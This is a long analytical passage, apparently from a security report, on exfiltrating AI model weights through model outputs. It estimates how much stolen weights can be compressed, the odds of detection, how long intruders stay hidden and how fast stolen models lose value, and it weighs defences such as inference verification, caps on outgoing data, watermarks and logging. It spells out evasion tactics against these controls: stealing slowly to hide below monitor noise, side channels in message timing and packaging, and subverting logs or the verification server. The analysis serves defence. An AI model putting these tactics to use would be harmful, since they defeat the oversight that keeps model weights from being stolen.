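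Qwen2-7B lost 9.3 points at 2.26 bits, even though that is much milder compression. It has nearly five times as many weights but got a twentieth of the repair training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it is harder to compress or just needed more repair.

On Qwen2-7B, unpacking slowly gave the thief a large advantage only at the most extreme compression. Compared with AQLM, a standard method that keeps models fast to run, the thief's method scored 14.5 points higher at 1.52 bits, less than one point higher at 2.26, and about the same at 3.01. At 1.52 bits, the model had already lost about half of its lead over guessing.

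### What remains of "16x to 100x"

Brown and colleagues summarise their results as 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The best evidence for the lower figure is Qwen2-1.5B compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, or about 14-fold. Sixteen-fold compression would mean one bit per parameter, which falls between two of the levels they tested. An earlier workshop version, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed only "up to" 16-fold.

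The evidence for the upper figure is much weaker. For Llama-3-70B, the team measured the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. The difference stayed very small even at 0.1 bits per parameter, which would be 160-fold compression. They didn't test whether the compressed model could still do anything, citing a lack of resources.

Error in the weights is a poor measure of what a model can do. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) compressed Qwen3-1.7B to about two bits per weight and then adjusted only the scaling factors shared by groups of weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 14.8% to 47.5%, while the relative error in its weights barely changed, from 0.386 to 0.393.

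The squared difference also depends on how large the weights are, and larger models tend to have smaller weights, which may partly explain the low error for Llama-3-70B. If weights were independent draws from a bell curve, even the best possible compression to b bits per weight would leave an error of 2^(−2b) times their variance, which is 20% of the variance at 1.15 bits and 87% at 0.1 bits. A close copy at 0.1 bits is therefore possible only if the weights contain strong patterns.

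Other research on extreme compression stays far above 0.1 bits. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports cutting memory use by a factor of 20.7 at 0.7 bits, and *ShamAN-Q* (2026) tests 0.8 to 1 bit on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The 188-day estimate for stealing a GPT-4-sized model through text is based on 32-fold compression (half a bit per parameter), slightly more than any compression in the table. The theft would take 431 days with 14-fold compression, and 848 days with the 7.1-fold compression of Qwen2-7B.

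If attackers could compress weights fourteenfold, they would also cancel most of what a developer gains by compressing customers' answers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes text as intrinsically more compressible than weights, but this is safe to assume only for lossless compression. The best lossless method compressed chatbot text about elevenfold.

### Results on larger models in 2026

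PrismML, a start-up, has compressed a model with 27 billion parameters to 1.125 bits per weight. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, this shrinks the model from 54 GB to 3.9 GB, also about 14-fold, and it runs on a phone. Its average over 15 benchmarks fell from 85.0 to 76.1, and its score for using software tools fell from 80 to 66. If a provider can run a model at this size, a thief gains much less than it seemed from being able to unpack the weights slowly.

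Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, tested this one-bit model on four programming benchmarks. On its first attempt, it solved 2.2 to 8.3 percentage points fewer problems than the original. With two to four attempts and tests to choose among them, it matched the original's first-attempt score on all four benchmarks. A thief with spare computing power could therefore make up for some of the damage from compression without repair training, at least on tasks where a program can check the answer.

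Long chains of reasoning suffer more. Sukthanker and Cameron compared several versions of Qwen3, including PrismML's one-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 16 | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, *ThinkBit* | 2.03 | 64.8 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, PrismML | 1.13 | 57.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 16 | 55.5 | 41.4 |

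The one-bit version of the larger model still beats the uncompressed small model on MMLU but does far worse on AIME, so an attacker who wanted strong math performance would be better off with the small model. Brown and colleagues relied on MMLU and text prediction, so their results may understate how much performance a modern reasoning model would lose when compressed.

Larger models seem to tolerate compression better, as Brown and colleagues suspected from the errors in their compressed weights. In the *ThinkBit* tests, compression to between 2 and 2.4 bits lowered MATH-500 scores by 18.2 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 4.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.7 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

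In *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. Their format keeps half of the weights in the model's experts and stores each in four bits. Including the data needed to unpack them, this averages about 2.6 bits per original weight. The trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 kept 96% of its average score, and a 30-billion-parameter model kept 89%.

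Heavier compression still noticeably degrades very large models. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, reports that DeepSeek-V3.1's score on a coding benchmark fell from 76.1 to 75.6 in its 3-bit version, 66.7 in its 2-bit version and 57.8 in its 1-bit version. These labels are nominal. The smallest "1-bit" file for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 is 594 GB according to *Kimi K3 GGUF*, or 1.7 bits per parameter.

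All of these large-model results come from formats that people can run directly. A thief who unpacked a trillion-parameter model and trained it further might get a better copy at the same size, but none of these studies tested this.

### When the file is already small

The 14-fold figure compares the stolen copy with 16-bit weights, but many models never run in that form. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format and Qwen3.6-27B in both 16-bit and 8-bit versions. Kimi-K2.5 also comes in a four-bit format, at about 595 GB. A thief who breaks into an inference server finds the version the developer is serving.

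For the GPT-4-sized model and text-only answers, the thief's gain depends on that version as follows:

| Bits per weight on the server | Time without further compression | Gain from compressing to 1.15 bits | Gain from compressing to 2.26 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,000 days | 14-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 8 | 3,000 days | 7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 4 | 1,500 days | 3.5-fold | 1.8-fold |

Stealing the compressed weights takes 431 days at 1.15 bits, or 848 at 2.26, whichever version is on the server. This assumes that an 8-bit or 4-bit model survives further compression as well as a 16-bit one. Compression saves the attacker less time when the server holds one of these smaller versions, because the developer has already done part of the compression. Switching from 16 bits to 4 therefore helps a skilled thief little or not at all, although it makes the theft four times faster for one who can't compress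 the weights.

Dividing the size of a four-bit file by 14 would be a mistake, because it would give 0.29 bits per parameter, half the lowest level at which Brown and colleagues tested a Qwen2 model.

### The cost of repairing a stolen copy

Repair takes far less compute than training a model from scratch. The billion tokens used to repair Qwen2-1.5B were about 0.014% of the seven trillion that Alibaba used to train it, and each token takes about as much compute to process in repair as in the original training. Larger models may not need many more tokens. Sukthanker and Cameron used 2.1 billion in the final repair of their smallest model and 1.1 billion for the two larger ones, though they didn't measure the minimum each one needed.

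The thief needs enough hardware to train the full model. Training a GPT-4-sized model takes several times more memory than its 3.6 terabytes of weights, so the thief would need hundreds of data-centre chips. A government or a rival AI company could get them, but a small criminal group would find it hard.

The thief also lacks the original model, which developers can use to repair a compressed copy. Sukthanker and Cameron trained each compressed model to match the probabilities that the original gave to every next token. A thief would have to train on public text or answers collected from the developer's service instead. Even with the original available, training that included full worked solutions raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score only from 28.8 to 46.9, well short of the original's 71.2.

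None of this repair work counts towards T. But the attacker has to compress the weights on the compromised servers before sending them out. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the defender might notice the extra computation, which their model of the attack leaves out.

### Making weights harder to compress

Brown and colleagues also tested defences, including training the model so that its weights are less alike, because compression exploits similarities between them. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix, and the weights became 3% to 10% harder to compress.

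If that means the thief needs 3% to 10% more bits for an equally good copy, the slowdown factor is 1.03 to 1.10, and the 431-day theft takes 444 to 474 days. Even this range is uncertain, because the team measured error in the weights, not how well a stolen copy would work after repair.

### Changing the weights over time

Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023 that a server could regularly change a model's weights without changing the model's answers. Suppose a model uses two of its weights only by multiplying them together. The server could store 2 and 3 today and 4 and 1.5 tomorrow, and the product would still be 6. A thief who took the 2 today and the 1.5 tomorrow would get 3 instead of 6. Brown and colleagues studied a version that does this with whole matrices.

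If this worked, the thief would have to take the entire model between two changes. With a change every day, a 431-day theft would produce 431 fragments that didn't fit together.

The paper finds that an attacker can defeat this defence by converting each version to a standard form before sending any of it, which is possible because every version has to give the same answers. In a test on one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a few dozen training steps were enough to make the converted weights useful again. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so the defence might still make theft somewhat harder, but Brown and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough alone. They also tried adding random noise to the weights, which increased the attacker's errors by nearly 50% but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%. They expect that a skilled attacker could filter the noise out.

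### Forensic watermarks

A forensic watermark is a hidden label in the weights that shows where and when a stolen copy was taken. Brown and colleagues encoded 128 bits, enough for a date and a server's location, as tiny changes to many weights in one layer. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one data-centre chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole label.

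The paper calls this defence effective and cheap, but the test was much milder than the theft it describes. In that theft, the attacker compresses the weights to about one bit each and then trains the model on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the test. Spreading each bit of the label over many weights should help the label survive, because random errors partly cancel out. But the team didn't test heavy compression or deliberate attempts to remove the label.

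A watermark has a slowdown factor of 1 because the thief sends the same amount of data at the same rate. It can help a developer find the server that leaked and support a legal claim, but only after the developer gets hold of the stolen weights. A thief who keeps the weights private and lets others see only the model's answers never exposes the watermark.

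## What a delay is worth: detection, response and ageing models

A longer theft can fail because the developer notices and stops it, or because the model loses most of its value before the copy is complete. A slowdown factor's worth depends on how much more likely it makes either outcome.

### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts into three speeds. A fast theft is over before anyone can step in. In their example, an attacker controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which takes less than a second over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, so a security team has time to find and stop it. A slow theft lasts months or years, and by the time it ends the model may no longer be worth having.

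The boundaries depend on the developer. A team that responds within an hour can stop a five-day theft, but one that needs a week can't. A slowdown factor is worth most when it moves a theft across one of these boundaries. A factor of 200 turns seven minutes into 23 hours, which gives an alert team a chance to stop the theft. It turns one day into 200 days, by which time the model may be out of date. Turning 188 days into 103 years adds little if the model would have been obsolete after one year.

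A cap on outgoing data rules out the fastest thefts. Monitoring then forces the attacker to choose between sending data quickly, at the risk of discovery, and sending too little to be noticed. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, against an attacker who stays hidden, inference verification can extend response windows from days to months or years.

### The chance of finishing unnoticed

Brown and colleagues turn days into a probability of success. They assume that the developer has the same chance, p, of detecting the theft each day, and that the theft fails if the developer detects it at any point before the end. The thief's chance of success is then

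(1 − p)^T

where T is the time to exfiltrate in days. They set p to 0.001, or 0.1% a day. For their GPT-4-sized model, the formula gives:

| What users receive | Time without compression | Chance of success | Time with 32-fold compression | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | 99.98% |

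The same 32-fold compression greatly improves the thief's chances only when users receive nothing but text. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of detecting a theft each day, detection takes 1,000 days on average. Compression shortens the text-only theft from 6,000 days, six times that average, to 188 days, less than a fifth of it. When users receive more than text, the theft takes 118 days even without compression and would already go unnoticed most of the time, so shortening it further gains the thief little.

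With the milder compression in the experiments on small models, the thief's chances fall to 65% for the 431-day theft (14-fold compression) and 43% for the 848-day theft (7.1-fold).

A developer can also use the formula to work out how good its detection has to be. To limit the thief's chance of success to 1%, it would need a 1.1% chance each day of detecting a 431-day theft, 3.8% for a 118-day theft and 71% for a 3.7-day theft.

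The formula leaves out the time the developer needs to respond. If stopping a theft takes R days after detection, an alarm in the last R days comes too late. The thief's chance of success becomes (1 − p)^(T − R), or 100% if T is shorter than R. A two-day response makes almost no difference to a 431-day theft, but in a 3.7-day theft it means that only alarms in the first 1.7 days help. Even with a 50% chance of detection each day, the thief would then succeed 31% of the time, compared with 8% if the developer could respond instantly.

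### Whether a slow thief is safer

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for more active attackers being easier to detect. This has little effect on their comparison of compressed and uncompressed weights, because compression reduces the total amount to send and can leave the daily amount unchanged. But it matters a great deal when comparing attackers who send data at different rates, and therefore when judging what a cap achieves.

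The daily chance of detection stays constant if the developer finds the thief for reasons unrelated to the transfer, for example because an engineer comes across the malware. The thief should then finish as quickly as possible, so a lower cap is very useful. If the thief was using the whole cap, halving it doubles the length of the theft and squares the thief's chance of success, so a 65% chance becomes 42%.

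If each stolen piece carries its own small risk of detection, the daily chance of detection rises in proportion to the rate of theft. Spot checks can work this way. Suppose each altered message carries 2 KB of weights, so a 1 TB model fills 500 million messages. A verifier that replays one message in 10,000 will check about 50,000 of them. If it recognises only one in 1,000 of those as altered, it will raise about 50 alarms, the first after roughly 2% of the model has left. Sending the same messages over a year instead of a week doesn't change the number of alarms.

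In this case the chance of detection depends only on the volume stolen, so a lower cap doesn't make an alarm more likely. It does give the developer more time to respond to one. If responding takes two days, an alarm in the last two days of the theft comes too late. Those two days are half of a four-day theft but only a twentieth of a 40-day theft.

The daily chance of detection can also rise faster than the rate of theft, because normal variation hides small thefts. Suppose a monitor raises 10,000 false alarms on an ordinary day, give or take 100. A thief who causes 1,000 extra alarms in one day stands out, since that is ten times the usual variation. If the thief spreads them over 100 days, the developer gets 1,001,000 alarms when it expected 1,000,000, give or take 1,000, so the extra alarms could easily be chance. The monitor that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested on Llama-3.2-3B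 similarly caught the fastest attacks and missed the slowest.

A slow thief is safer here and may already be sending much less than the cap allows. Lowering the cap then doesn't slow the theft until the cap falls below the thief's chosen rate, although it still rules out a theft too fast for anyone to stop.

The difference is large. Take the 431-day theft, with a 0.1% daily chance of detection at its original speed, and let the thief slow down or speed up tenfold:

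| Speed | Length of theft | Success if daily chance is constant | Success if it rises in proportion | Success if it rises with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 4,313 days | 1% | 65% | 96% |
| Original | 431 days | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Ten times | 43 days | 96% | 65% | 1% |

A real developer would probably use several kinds of detection at once. If malware searches have a constant 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, traffic monitoring might add another 0.1% at the original speed, rising with the square of the speed. In that case the thief does best at the original speed, where the theft succeeds 42% of the time, compared with about 1% at a tenth of the speed or at ten times the speed.

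Compressing the weights can reduce a slow thief's chance of detection by a larger factor than it reduces the file size. Suppose the thief has a fixed deadline and the daily chance of detection rises with the square of the transfer rate. If the copy is 14 times smaller, the thief can send 14 times less each day, which makes detection on any given day about 196 times less likely.

All these calculations also assume that each day brings an independent chance of catching the thief. But a developer who missed the theft yesterday because of a blind spot will probably miss it today too. Suppose the daily chance of detection is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The 6,000-day theft then succeeds 27% of the time instead of 0.2%, because the developer's monitoring may be the kind that hardly ever works. The 188-day theft succeeds 57% of the time instead of 83%. Very long times to exfiltrate are therefore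 less reassuring than the simple formula suggests.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Brown and colleagues chose 0.1% a day because they assumed attackers would keep their activity low enough to avoid notice, and they call the figure highly situational. Records of real break-ins offer a rough check. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) summarised more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant Consulting, part of Google, spent investigating intrusions in 2025. The median dwell time, how long an intruder is in a network before the victim finds out, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

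Spies stayed hidden much longer, with a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Some intruders using malware called BRICKSTORM remained for nearly 400 days. They installed it on equipment such as routers and remote-access gateways, which usually can't run ordinary security software. Mandiant links the rise in the overall median to intruders who stay hidden longer, often on such devices.

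If the daily chance of detection is constant, a median of 122 days corresponds to 0.57% a day, and a median of 14 days to 4.8%. Brown and colleagues' 0.1% corresponds to a median of 693 days, so their developer is much slower to notice than Mandiant's typical client, even when the intruder is a spy. Putting these values into their formula gives the thief's chance of success:

| Time to exfiltrate | Median detection time of 693 days | 122 days | 14 days |
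|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 days | 99.6% | 98% | 83% |
| 118 days | 89% | 51% | 0.3% |
| 188 days | 83% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 431 days | 65% | 9% | Almost 0 |

Better detection changes which thefts benefit from compression. Cutting a theft from 118 days to 3.7 hardly mattered when the chance of detection was 0.1% a day. Against a developer who usually finds intruders within 14 days, the same cut raises the thief's chance of success from 0.3% to 83%.

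The column for 122 days is probably the most relevant, since a state trying to steal a leading model would behave more like a spy than a ransomware gang. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to collect a ransom, which keeps the overall median short. Dwell times are an imperfect guide to p because they include the days before any data leaves and are recorded only for break-ins that somebody discovered. Including undiscovered thefts would make the median longer. But an AI developer that watches a few predictable servers may detect intruders sooner than an ordinary company. In 52% of Mandiant's cases the victim's own staff found the first evidence, up from 43% in 2024.

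Long thefts also outlast many companies' records. Kutscher warns that organisations often keep logs for only 90 days, too short a time to show how a 400-day intrusion began. A developer with 90-day logs who discovered the 431-day theft on day 400 would have records of less than a quarter of the transfer so far, and couldn't tell how much of the model the thief still lacked. Keeping every answer for 431 days at 1 TB a day takes 431 TB of storage, which a large AI company can easily afford.

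### What happens after an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues recommend treating detection signals as evidence of a possible theft, not proof. They suggest that the developer limit how much the suspicious accounts receive, isolate the machines that produced the suspicious answers, ask the users for an explanation, and start a wider investigation if several systems show the same signs.

Limiting traffic from suspicious accounts is useful because it can take effect before anyone knows whether the alarm is real. Suppose a ten-day theft is half finished when the developer cuts the suspicious accounts to a tenth of their usual traffic. The remaining five days become 50, while an honest customer flagged by mistake only gets slower service. The thief could get around the limit by opening new accounts, so Rinberg and colleagues would combine it with identity checks.

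A stricter option is to hold back every answer until it passes the verification server's check, and regenerate any that fail. The response time then falls to zero for any hidden data that the verifier detects. But customers have to wait for the check, and the developer has to replay all its traffic instead of a small sample. Since replaying an answer is three to five times faster than writing it, this could increase the computing needed by a fifth to a third.

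A developer should count the response time R until the intruder is out, not just until the connection is cut, because an intruder who still has access can resume the transfer later. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up work.

Random checks might also deter some thieves. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a developer needn't catch every attempt if the expected penalty is high enough, provided that accounts belong to identifiable people and nobody can take the whole model in one attempt. The threat of a penalty would matter to an employee or a business customer, but a foreign intelligence service that uses false identities would risk little more than losing its accounts.

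### How quickly a model loses its lead

A thief has little reason to spend a year stealing a model if an equally good open-weight model will be free to download in three months. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long stolen weights stay valuable.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days later open models reached the same scores as closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

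The lag is longer for some abilities. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills in October 2026. A little earlier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a lag of four to seven months.

| Ability | Lag of open models | Measured by |
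|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks, mid-2026 | Nearly 7 months | AISI |

AISI's long test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it had fewer such networks to test on. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the best open model for cyber skills when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

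These lags change, and they are a better guide to recent months than to the next few years. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025. A lag in months also gives little information about the size of the difference in ability. Epoch AI's four-month lag amounted to eight points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A thief also has to finish before the developer takes the model off its inference servers. If a developer serves a model for a year, a 431-day theft can't finish, even if nobody notices. The thief can't use pieces of the old model to complete a copy of a newly trained one. A small update hinders the thief less, because it may change most weights by less than the thief's compression does. And if the developer keeps the retired weights on another machine, the thief can try to steal them from there.

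### Detection and ageing in one example

Suppose that the value of a stolen model falls steadily from 100% on its release day to zero when open models catch up. The thief's expected gain, as a share of the model's value at release, is the chance of finishing multiplied by the value left on the last day:

(1 − p)^(T − R) × (1 − T / G)

where G is how long the lead lasts. If T is longer than G, the gain is zero.

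If a service sends out 1 TB of text a day, a thief who imitates the model's normal text needs 41 days to steal a 1 TB model stored at 16 bits per weight, or 200 days if the service uses inference verification. Compressing the weights 14-fold reduces these times to about 3 and 14 days. This example assumes that the theft starts on release day, the median detection time is 122 days, and the response takes two days. The last two columns compare a general lead of 93 days with a cyber lead of about 200 days.

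| Theft | Days | Chance of finishing | Expected gain if G = 93 | Expected gain if G = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights, no verification | 3 | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Compressed weights, verification | 14 | 93% | 79% | 87% |
| Uncompressed weights, no verification | 41 | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Uncompressed weights, verification | 200 | 32% | 0% | 0% |

Verification removes all of the expected gain for the thief who can't compress the weights, but less than a fifth for the one who can. With a 93-day lead, the model loses 44% of its value during the 41-day theft, while the thief has only a 20% chance of being stopped, so ageing protects the developer more than detection does.

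Faster detection would make the same delay more valuable. With a median detection time of 14 days, verification cuts the compressing thief's expected gain from 92% to 47%, because the extra 11 days give the developer a good chance of noticing the theft.

The expected gain also depends on when the theft starts. If the break-in happens 60 days after release, only 33 days of the 93-day lead remain, and a 14-day theft has an expected gain of 19%. Repairing a compressed copy also takes time, and 20 days of repair would reduce the 79% in the table to 59%. A thief who reached the model before its release would have more time than the table allows.

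The steady fall to zero is the weakest assumption in the example. A company might pay for a model only slightly better than the free ones, or pay nothing unless the model is far better.

### When old weights remain dangerous

As a stolen model ages, the thief's advantage over people who use open models shrinks, but the model can still do everything it could on release day. A model six months behind the best can do serious harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

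One more stolen copy adds little risk if open models can already do the same damage, but stolen weights remain especially dangerous while open models lag behind. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warned that the lag it had measured between closed and open models can't be used to predict whether open models will match those jumps. If they take two years, a stolen copy of either model would stay ahead of open models for that long.

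A theft can also take away time defenders are counting on. AISI describes the lag as a preparation period in which defenders can use the best closed models to secure their systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A theft that takes 14 days shortens that period from several months to two weeks.

The loss is also permanent. If a thief publishes the weights, the developer cannot withdraw them, just as it could not withdraw an open model, a risk that AISI calls irreversible. Even with a private copy, the thief can look for ways around the model's safeguards without the developer seeing the attempts. This is useful for as long as the developer serves that model or closely related ones.

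A developer who mainly fears losing a commercial lead can reasonably include ageing in the calculation. Leaving it out is safer for a model that could help someone cause mass harm, and the 200-day theft in the example then still has a 32% chance of success.

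## What a slowdown factor assumes and leaves out

A 200-day estimate for a theft holds only if all the stolen data has to leave inside answers that the developer checks. If the attacker can send even a little of it some other way, the theft can be much faster.

### Channels that the defence doesn't cover

Suppose an attacker could originally send C bits a day, and a share f of that capacity lies outside the defence. The attacker can still send f × C bits a day through the unprotected part. A defence of strength k reduces the rest to (1 − f) × C / k. Dividing C by the sum of these two amounts gives the overall slowdown:

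S = 1 / ((1 − f)/k + f)

The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole computer. With k = 200 and f = 1%, S is 1 / (0.00495 + 0.01), or about 67.

| Share that escapes (f) | Slowdown if k = 10 | Slowdown if k = 200 | Slowdown if k = 2,000 | Highest possible slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | No limit |
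| 0.1% | 9.9 | 167 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 67 | 95 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 18 | 20 | 20 |

The slowdown S can't exceed 1/f, where f is the share of the servers' output that the defence doesn't cover, however strong the defence is. If a 200-fold defence misses 5% of the output, the slowdown is about 18. Making the defence ten times stronger raises that only to about 20, while covering the missing 5% raises it to 200. To keep the slowdown at 180 or more, the developer has to hold the unprotected share below about 0.06%, or 0.6 GB for every terabyte the servers send.

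A small exemption may still be acceptable. Karvonen suggested that a developer could leave 1 GB a day unfiltered, because stealing 2 TB of weights through that traffic alone would take 2,000 days. But the attacker can also use the protected traffic. If the servers send 1 TB a day and verification limits the hidden data in it to 5 GB, the attacker gets about 6 GB a day and needs 333 days, compared with 400 days without the exemption.

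### How large the leftover channels are

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimated how much data could still escape from a closely watched data centre. They designed a gateway that records everything entering or leaving the data centre, so that inspectors could check whether its operator is keeping an international agreement on AI. The operator is the suspect, and has at least as much control over the servers as a thief would. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's header that a sender could choose freely, and releases messages on a fixed schedule. The team hasn't yet tested the whole design, so its estimates are calculations rather than measurements.

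Faked hardware failures are the slowest of these channels. A cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 real failures a day, and an operator could send information by choosing where a "failed" answer breaks off. Each break carries at most 13 bits, so 96 breaks a day would carry at most about 156 bytes.

Message timing can carry more data. If the gateway holds messages for ten milliseconds and then releases them together, the number of messages in each batch can carry up to 19 bits, which is 1,900 bits a second, or about 20 MB a day. The order in which different customers' messages leave could carry much more, so Cankaya and colleagues would keep both the number and the order fixed.

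Even with inference verification, the model's answers are by far the largest channel left. At 0.1 hidden bits per token, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send 1 TB in 2.3 days. The team calls this a worst case, and it is an extreme one, since the cluster would write 35 trillion tokens a day. Google processed about 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, so if a tenth of those were output, the cluster would write about three times as much as all of Google's models. Still, when traffic is large enough, a slowdown of about 200 can leave only a few days before the weights are leaked.

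Services that show an answer as the model writes it often send one token per message, with roughly 200 bytes of packaging and two bytes of text. If an attacker could freely choose one bit of that packaging, the leak would rise from 0.08 to 1.08 bits per token, and the slowdown would fall from 200 to 15. The developer therefore has to check the text and either check the packaging or keep it fixed.

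### Whether defences multiply

The slowdowns from two defences don't necessarily multiply when both limit the same channel. For example, if a developer compresses its text tenfold, lowers the cap on outgoing data to match, and adds verification with a slowdown of 200, the combined slowdown may not be 2,000.

An uncompressed answer of 500 tokens takes 8,000 bits. Verification allows at most 40 of them to be hidden data, or 0.08 bits per token. Compression shrinks the answer to 800 bits by removing what a model can predict, but it can't remove the 40 hidden bits, because the receiver needs them and the model can't predict them. The hidden share therefore rises from 0.5% to 5%, while the leak stays at 0.08 bits per token. Neither defence ensures that the answer carries only four hidden bits, as a 2,000-fold slowdown would require.

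The two defences are still worth combining because they slow down different attackers. Verification detects altered answers but doesn't necessarily stop them, so it doesn't slow an attacker who is willing to be discovered. The cap does. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of text a day, with the unpredictability measured on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the times are:

| Defence | Attacker who accepts discovery | Attacker who stays hidden |
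|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 41 days |
| Text compression and a lower cap | 10 days | 41 days |
| Verification | 1 day | 200 days |
| Both | 10 days | 200 days |

Karvonen's perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a small model assigns too low a probability, raised a similar question. A critic objected that any text that passes the filter is compressible, so the developer should compress it and lower the cap instead. Karvonen replied that the filter could run before the compression step, and would work best against an attacker who controls only some of the machines.

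The critic is right if the attacker controls every server, because a filter that allows 1.6 bits of surprise per token then gives the same limit as a cap of 1.6 bits per token, and the cap is easier to enforce. But a site-wide cap would let one compromised server use the other servers' spare capacity, while a filter restricts what that server can put into each message.

Petrie and Mühlhäuser (2026) state in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* that the better a permitted computation predicts each output token, the less bandwidth remains for anything else. Compression, filtering and verification all rely on such predictions. If a developer uses several of these methods against the same attacker, the one with the tightest limit determines the result.

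Slowdown factors multiply when they change different terms of the formula for time to exfiltrate. If a developer halves the number of fake accounts an attacker can run, the theft takes twice as long, regardless of what share of each answer can hold hidden data. This holds only if the attacker can't make up for the lost accounts by requesting more through the remaining ones.

An attacker who compresses the weights has less data to send, so the theft takes proportionally less time. The 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues report would cut 200 days to 12.5, and the 14-fold compression that their experiments support better would cut it to about 14. The slowdown factor stays at 200 because compression shortens the undefended theft by the same proportion, from one day to an hour and a half in the 16-fold case.

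Leaks and compression together can cancel almost the whole defence. If 5% of the capacity escapes, the slowdown factor is 18, and an attacker who compresses the weights 16-fold finishes in about 27 hours. With neither defence nor compression, the theft would take 24 hours.

### The conditions behind the 200-fold figure

Rinberg and colleagues list the conditions that their limit on hidden data depends on. The table gives estimates of how much of the 200-fold slowdown remains if one condition fails and nothing else checks the text.

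| Condition | What the attacker could do without it | Remaining slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| No side channels | Send data through timing or another unwatched signal | 67 if 1% escapes |
| Complete, accurate logs | Send answers that the logs omit or misreport | 18 if 5% escapes, 1 if everything does |
| An honest verification server | Make altered answers pass | 1 |
| Unpredictable choice of answers to check | Alter only the answers that nobody will check | About 1 |
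| Trusted random numbers | Choose random numbers that produce the wanted answers | About 41 |

Where the table shows a slowdown of 1, a filter that forces the attacker to imitate normal text would keep the slowdown near 41. A cap also still applies if any of these conditions fails, as long as the data has to pass through the capped connection.

The verifier replays what the log contains, so the log has to match what customers received. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a hash of every record, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the record. A trusted logging device would sign the hashes and other systems would keep copies, so an attacker would have to alter many systems at once to change a record unnoticed. This protects a record after the device has written it, but it doesn't help if the server sends one answer to the log and another to the customer. The gateway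 that Cankaya and colleagues propose avoids that problem by hashing the data that passes through the cable.

An intruder who got into the inference servers may be able to get into the verification server too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the verification server, keeping its code simple, or having separate teams run several of them. The server could also run a version of the code from before the intrusion, but the developer would need to know when the intrusion began, which is difficult if spies typically stay hidden for months.

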